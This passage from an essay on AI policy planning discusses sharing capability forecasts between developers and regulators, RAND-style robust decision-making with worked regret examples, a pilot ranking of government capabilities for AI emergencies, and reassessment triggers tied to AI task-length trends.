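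A company and its regulator could adopt the same scenarios now, without revealing secrets or accepting each other's forecasts. They could then test whether a rule works in each scenario. For example, an annual review of safety frameworks is adequate if progress stalls but far too slow if it accelerates. A regulator that sees this can add a faster review for emergencies before anyone knows which scenario will occur.

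The OECD scenarios are much less useful for choosing a date, because they don't come with probabilities. A safety team that plans for the 10th percentile cannot apply that rule to "progress accelerates" without knowing how likely it is. The best models have also improved since the OECD published the scenarios early in 2026, so a future in which AI stays at its early-2026 level is no longer worth planning for, although progress could still stall at a higher level.

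The Forecasting Research Institute's panel fills part of this gap. It repeatedly surveys the same specialists and asks for probabilities, so readers can see how opinions change and check the forecasts when questions resolve. If the panel gave the OECD's acceleration scenario a 15% chance by 2030, the same safety team would know to be ready for it by then, while a compute buyer that needed 80% confidence would know to ignore it.

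Most of the panel cannot see the companies' unreleased models, so they are likely to be late in noticing a sudden improvement inside one laboratory. But they have less reason than the companies to mislead anyone, because a high forecast would not expose them to a regulator's inspection and they have no share sale to promote.

| Candidate | Who supplies the forecasts | What a planner gets | Main weakness |
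|---|---|---|---|
| EU industry estimate, under discussion | Companies that signed the Code | A combined probability, perhaps twice a year | Hides the leading company |
| OECD scenarios | An international organisation | Four descriptions of AI in 2030 | No probabilities |
| Forecasting Research Institute panel | Specialists and skilled generalist forecasters | Dated probabilities that anyone can check later | Little access to unreleased models |

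These candidates work better together than separately. The OECD's scenarios could set the range, the panel could assign probabilities to them, and the AI Office could use the companies' private answers to learn when one developer is much closer to a tier than outsiders think. A large gap between the panel's forecasts and the companies' would also be useful. If the panel puts the chance that any company reaches a tier at 30% while one company privately puts its own at 80%, the Office should find out what that company has seen.

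The EU survey would still leave out some important developers. Meta declined to sign the Code in 2025, and the EU has no authority over a laboratory that does not sell in Europe. According to Uuk, the Commission is pursuing wider cooperation on AI through the G7, the G20 and the UN. However, companies may be reluctant to share confidential forecasts with a larger group of governments. Public scenarios and outside panels would be much easier to extend to other countries.

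### What to share and what to keep separate

Definitions are the easiest thing to share and the most urgent. A common description of an eight-hour cyber task reveals no company's plans, and without one, every later comparison of forecasts is suspect. The description will need regular revision because models soon become too capable for the tests. The old definitions should stay in use until the forecasts made under them have been judged, because otherwise companies could avoid being held to a bad forecast by changing the definition.

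If everyone adopted the same definition, developers might train models to do well on the common test, or concentrate on the dangers it measures and neglect others, so a few alternative tests should be kept. A number that everyone relies on can also become outdated if officials do not update it, as happened with the AI Act's compute threshold. But these problems are much smaller than having several companies use the same words for different levels of danger.

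Data are also worth sharing, but who should receive them depends on how sensitive they are. The Code encourages companies to share evaluation methods and infrastructure, and they could publish results on common tests soon after releasing a model. Compute plans and results for unreleased models are more sensitive, so companies should give them only to the regulator or an independent evaluator. METR's October report on Anthropic, which drew on evidence the public could not see, is a useful precedent.

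Shared data would probably improve planning more than a shared forecast. Two analysts who disagree about the future can both use a reliable record of when earlier models reached each level of capability, and each can find mistakes in the other's work. If they receive only a combined probability, they have to accept or reject it.

Forecast distributions should be available to everyone but should not be merged into one official forecast. A regulator can learn more from a company's estimate of 80%, the panel's 30% and a trend that implies 50% than from an average of the three, because it can use the disagreement to decide what to investigate. Each forecast needs a date, a stated question and a named source. If a company's name must stay confidential, the regulator should keep it on record with the past forecasts, so that somebody can eventually check who was right.

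Planning assumptions should stay separate, since even departments of one company can sensibly plan for different years. Developers that agreed on how much demand to plan for would come close to agreeing on how much capacity to build, which competition authorities would have good reason to investigate. If they all built for the same wrong year, the whole industry would have too many or too few data centres.

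A regulator can still set a minimum, for example by requiring each developer to have its safeguards ready by the date when that developer's own forecast gives a 10% chance of reaching the next tier. Developers could prepare earlier. The regulator would be choosing how much risk the public should bear, a decision that belongs to a public authority and can't be derived from the companies' forecasts.

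## Planning that holds up when forecasts disagree

A regulator still has to decide how many inspectors to hire when a company puts the chance of an AI capability arriving at 80% and an outside panel puts it at 30%. *Robust decision-making*, which researchers at RAND developed around 2000, lets the regulator decide without first settling who is right. Planners start with the plans they are considering and test each against many different futures. They prefer a plan that does acceptably in most of them, even if another would do better in the most likely one.

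*Making Good Decisions Without Predictions* (Lempert, Popper and colleagues, 2013) calls the usual approach "predict-then-act", in which analysts agree on a forecast and then look for the best plan for it. This works well when forecasts are accurate and nobody disputes them. Otherwise people argue about the forecast instead of the plan, or choose a plan that fails when the future turns out differently. *Supporting Climate-Related Decisions Under Uncertainty* (Lempert, 2025) still describes the aim as improving decisions rather than predictions.

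One RAND case concerns the Inland Empire Utilities Agency, which supplies water in a fast-growing part of Southern California. The agency's 2005 plan relied on 75% more groundwater and 600% more recycled water, and did not account for climate change. RAND ran the plan through a computer model 200 times with different assumptions about the climate, the economy and how well the agency would carry it out. The plan failed in about 120 runs, meaning that the total cost, including the cost of shortages, was at least 20% above the agency's best estimate.

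The analysts then found that the plan failed only when three things happened together: rainfall fell by at least 10%, the amount of rain soaking into the ground fell by at least 3%, and climate change affected imported water more than expected. The agency tried keeping the same plan but checking every five years whether the gap between supply and demand had grown too large, and acting if it had. This cut the failures to about 30. The agency chose a version that also expanded recycling and the storage of surplus water immediately, which failed in 25.

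These failures occurred in a simulation that the method's own developers ran. The philosophers Mogensen and Thorstad (2022) point out in *Tough enough?* that nobody has been able to observe whether such plans turn out better over the long run. Studies so far have looked at how people use the tools and what they think of them.

The method can still expose an assumption that the conclusion depends on. In 2007 the US Congress was deciding whether to renew a federal guarantee for terrorism insurance. The Treasury and the Congressional Budget Office assumed that Congress would pay nothing to uninsured property owners after a large attack, and concluded that the guarantee would cost taxpayers money. RAND varied 17 assumptions over thousands of model runs. It found that the guarantee would save taxpayers money at almost any other level of compensation, and Congress renewed it.

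### Good enough in most futures

Suppose a government wants a centre for testing dangerous AI capabilities. It can build a small one, a large one, or a small one that it can expand later. The table gives invented costs, in millions of pounds, for each option under the OECD's four futures. These costs include the harm from threats that the centre misses.

| Plan | Progress stalls | Progress slows | Progress continues | Progress accelerates |
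|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 20 | 40 | 130 | 400 |
| Expandable | 35 | 50 | 120 | 200 |
| Large | 100 | 100 | 110 | 150 |

A government that thought a slowdown most likely, and planned only for that, would build the small centre. If progress accelerated instead, it would pay £250 million more than the best plan for that future would have cost. This difference is called *regret*. If the government will accept a regret of up to £50 million, the small centre is acceptable in three futures, the large one in two and the expandable one in all four.

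The expandable centre is not the cheapest plan in any of the four futures, so a rule that picked the plan that was cheapest in the most futures would never choose it. Mogensen and Thorstad defend counting acceptable results by comparing it with approval voting, in which people vote for every candidate they find good enough. When voters can name only one favourite, similar candidates split the vote. For example, if 40% of voters want a carbon tax alone and 60% want a tax combined with subsidies, the tax alone can win if two combined policies split the 60%.

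Someone still has to decide how much regret is acceptable. If the government accepted at most £40 million, the expandable centre would exceed the limit in the accelerating future and tie with the small one. Mogensen and Thorstad found no guidance from the method's developers on where to set the limit.

Forecasts remain useful, but they can be much less precise. Lempert and colleagues suggest asking what someone would have to believe to reject one plan and choose another. Compared with the small centre, the expandable one costs at most £15 million more in the first three futures, and saves £200 million in the fourth. If *q* is the probability that progress accelerates, the expandable centre is certain to be cheaper on average when

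$$200q > 15(1-q) \quad\Rightarrow\quad q > \frac{15}{215} \approx 7\%$$

Forecasters who say 10% and 60% can therefore agree to reject the small centre. They may still disagree about the large one, which saves £50 million more than the expandable one if progress accelerates but costs £65 million more if progress stalls.

### A pilot for AI emergencies

Mengesha and colleagues used a similar approach in August 2026 to work out what capabilities a government would need in an AI emergency. They wanted a wide range of scenarios. American officials had once drawn up a list of emergency capabilities from 15 national scenarios, 12 of which were about terrorism, and the list was also weighted toward terrorism.

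To avoid this, the researchers chose three yes-or-no questions for each of their four threats. For cyberattacks, they asked whether someone intended the harm, whether only a few people had access to the AI, and whether it acted without human approval. The answers give eight possible combinations for each threat, and the researchers looked for scenarios across all of them. If several scenarios fitted one combination, they took the most severe. This produced a library of 28 or 29 scenarios (the paper gives both figures).

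They then listed 65 government capabilities, each consisting of an action and a target, such as containing a deployed model. For each scenario, raters judged whether the capability was relevant, whether a competent government could improvise it in time, and whether the response would fail without it. They also scored its effectiveness and its side effects on three-point scales. A government can apply different decision rules to the same ratings:

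| Rule | A capability counts in a scenario if |
|---|---|
| No-regret | It helps at least partly, without severe side effects |
| Decisive-only | It changes the course of the crisis, without severe side effects |
| Do-no-harm | It helps at least partly, and costs only money and effort |
| Load-bearing | It helps at least partly, and nothing can replace it |
| Worst-case | It meets the load-bearing rule in a scenario that threatens human survival |

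The researchers ranked each capability by the share of scenarios in which it counted. Mobilising institutions and acting jointly with other countries ranked highest under nearly every rule for what counted, so a government could begin with those before agreeing on how cautious to be. The exception was the decisive-only rule, because coordination was useful in many emergencies but rarely enough to change their course. Under that rule, mobilising institutions counted in only one of the 28 scenarios (0.04), while containing a deployed model ranked highest with nine (0.32).

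Four of the rules produced the same order, but their agreement is weaker evidence of stability than it seems because all four set the same minimum for effectiveness. The only rule with a higher minimum produced a different order.

The main limit is that Mengesha and colleagues rated only 13 of the 65 capabilities, each at most twice. Any of the other 52 might outrank coordination. Rating everything would mean covering 1,820 pairs of capabilities and scenarios (65 × 28), with up to five judgements for each. That is too much for one person, so they recommend dividing the pairs among many raters, with some overlap to measure agreement. They tried using language models as raters, but want such ratings checked against experts' ratings before anyone relies on them. They present their ranking as an illustration of the method, and it should not carry more weight than that.

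A tentative result, which a fuller study would need to confirm, is that in some scenarios where people lost control of AI, a government would need 12 of the 13 rated capabilities at once, with no substitute for any of them. If each had an independent 90% chance of working, all 12 would work only 28% of the time. Making one perfect would raise this to 31%, so a government would have to improve many capabilities together. The team judged that governments would need to prepare all but one of the 13 in advance.

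Mengesha and colleagues suggest two first steps that need few resources. A government can name the institution that would lead in each kind of crisis and check whether it already has working contacts with AI companies, their suppliers and allied regulators. These steps make sense even without the pilot's ranking, because officials can hardly use any other capability if nobody knows who is in charge.

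### Policies that do and do not depend on a date

Sarma and colleagues separate policies that are worth having on any timeline from those that make sense only on certain timelines. The first group includes technical experts in government, facilities to test AI systems, regular tracking of their abilities, and forums for international coordination. The second group includes strict near-term safety requirements and a wait-and-see approach to jobs, which rest on opposite assumptions about timing. Sarma and colleagues want governments to review such policies as evidence arrives.

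This division helps with a dispute over how much to prepare for short timelines. Those who favour early preparation argue that if very capable AI arrived in the early 2030s and the government was unprepared, companies might release dangerous models without safeguards while officials improvised the rules. If it came only in 2050, a government that had prepared would have paid early for expertise and test facilities it could still use.

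Opponents reply that money and skilled people devoted to a speculative emergency are not available for AI's present problems or its benefits. Badly designed rules could also do lasting harm. For example, restrictions on open models might leave a few large companies in control of the technology.

Both arguments are sound, but the first works best as a case for a testing centre and the second as a case against a hasty licensing system. Sarma and colleagues recommend actions that are valuable in many futures, which is enough to settle the easier decisions. A government considering a costly rule that helps only if AI arrives soon still has to judge how likely that is and how much harm a mistake in either direction would do.

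Even a testing centre can lose some of its value if advanced AI arrives late. Sarma and colleagues report that models often reach the top scores on leading benchmarks within two years of release. The centre's first tests would no longer be useful in 2050, though its staff and facilities might be.

#### When to reconsider

Sarma and colleagues propose two examples of triggers for reassessment. Governments should revise plans based on long timelines if AI systems can complete software projects lasting several weeks on their own, or if AI substantially automates more than half of AI research. They also list five kinds of evidence to follow:

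| Evidence | What it would help planners judge |
|---|---|
| Reasoning on unfamiliar problems | Whether current methods are enough for general intelligence |
| The share of AI research that AI performs | Whether progress could speed itself up |
| Productivity and the depth of adoption | How fast capabilities turn into economic effects |
| Training costs and the improvements they buy | Whether larger investments still produce better models |
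| Tests of cyber, biological and autonomous abilities | Whether a theoretical danger has become practical |

Their summary calls for concrete triggers, but a later chapter warns against letting them set off an automatic response. AI has already passed professional exams and other milestones that once seemed remarkable, and no single one changed policy much. People also dispute what it means when AI reaches a threshold, and the right response depends on circumstances that nobody can fully foresee.

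These two positions are compatible if a trigger requires a prompt review but leaves the outcome open. A review is more flexible than a developer's if-then commitment to a particular safeguard. It is also easier to ignore, so a government would need to say in advance who must conduct it and by when.

### When the warning comes too late

A trigger is useful only if someone can tell when AI has reached it. A two-week software project takes about 80 working hours, but METR's tests in May 2026 were reliable only for tasks of up to 16 hours. If horizons double every four months, AI would take about nine months to get from 16 hours to 80. During that time, officials relying on those tests could not have measured how close it was to the trigger. METR's November tests include much longer tasks, which helps. The trigger for AI research is harder to measure, because "substantially automated" can mean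 many things and the companies hold most of the data.

Sarma and colleagues propose tracking several imperfect indicators together and updating them far more often than once a year. They also want companies to keep standard records of how much research AI does, although they expect companies to be reluctant to share them. Using several indicators is safer than relying on one, as long as they don't all depend on the same tests or the same company's records.

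Events outside a company can matter as much as its own test results. In *The coordination gap in frontier AI safety policies* (2026), Mengesha argues that developers' policies are good at controlling what one company releases but adapt poorly to shocks from outside it. The paper recommends watching for outside signals and agreeing in advance how to respond. For instance, a company might review its security when a rival's model is stolen.

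Even a clear warning may leave too little time. Suppose AI becomes dangerous when it can complete 320-hour tasks, and the government starts expanding its testing centre when AI can complete 80-hour tasks. If task length doubles every four months, AI will reach the dangerous level eight months later. If the expansion takes 18 months, it will finish ten months too late.

Supporters of robust planning can answer that the government should do the slowest parts first. Just as the water agency combined immediate improvements with later reviews, the government could secure a site, a power supply and legal powers now, then buy equipment after the trigger. If that reduced the remaining work to six months, the centre would be ready two months early. But some preparations cannot be split into stages, and a government may not get the money for the first stage until the danger is obvious.

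Sarma and colleagues accept that many of the preparations they recommend may not be ready if human-level AI arrives between 2026 and 2029, as some company leaders predict. They advise starting immediately, with actions that take little time. Mengesha and colleagues deliberately limited their pilot to which capabilities a government should have, so it cannot help decide when to invest in them.

### How a forecast can return unnoticed

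The choice of scenarios can also favour a plan, even if nobody states a probability. Suppose the government replaces its single accelerating future with four versions, involving a cyberattack, a pathogen, a stolen model and a loss of control. In three of these four, the expandable centre grows too slowly and exceeds the £50 million limit. There are now seven futures, and the large centre is acceptable in five of them, the expandable one in four and the small one in three.

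The large centre wins because accelerating futures now make up four-sevenths of the list instead of a quarter. If *N* is the number of futures, and *a*ᵢ is 1 when a plan is acceptable in future *i* and 0 when it is not, the plan's score is

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} a_i$$

The share of futures in which a plan gives an acceptable result equals the probability of an acceptable result if all the futures are equally likely. Mogensen and Thorstad therefore worry that planners who count futures are "smuggling in probabilities via the back door".

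Mogensen and Thorstad consider the reply that planners could test a plan against many probability distributions instead of many futures, and count the distributions under which it does well enough. If the evidence is too weak to make any one distribution correct, the count is not a probability. They are unsure how persuasive this is, partly because supporters of these methods often call the probabilities "unknown", which suggests that correct ones exist. The reply does not work when planners count futures, because exactly one future will happen.

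A plan can be robust to one group of scenarios without being robust to another, and this affects real planning. In *Evaluating the sensitivity of robust water resource developments to climate change scenarios*, Geressu, Siderius and colleagues (2022) optimised water plans for robustness against different groups of climate scenarios and found important differences between the resulting plans.

Mengesha and colleagues acknowledge that their choice of scenarios acts as a hidden weighting. They could give each scenario an explicit weight, but that would bring back the forecasts they were trying to avoid. They argue that because they disclose the yes-or-no questions behind their scenarios, critics can see the bias and try other questions. Disclosing the questions is better than presenting an unexplained list, but their preference for severe scenarios still favours capabilities that matter in the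 worst cases.

Describing acceleration in four ways doesn't make it four times as likely. A planner can reduce the problem by repeating the analysis with a different set of scenarios and calculating the probability at which the preferred plan changes, as in the 7% example. Someone still has to judge whether the probability of acceleration is above that threshold, but people who disagree by decades about the date may agree on the answer.
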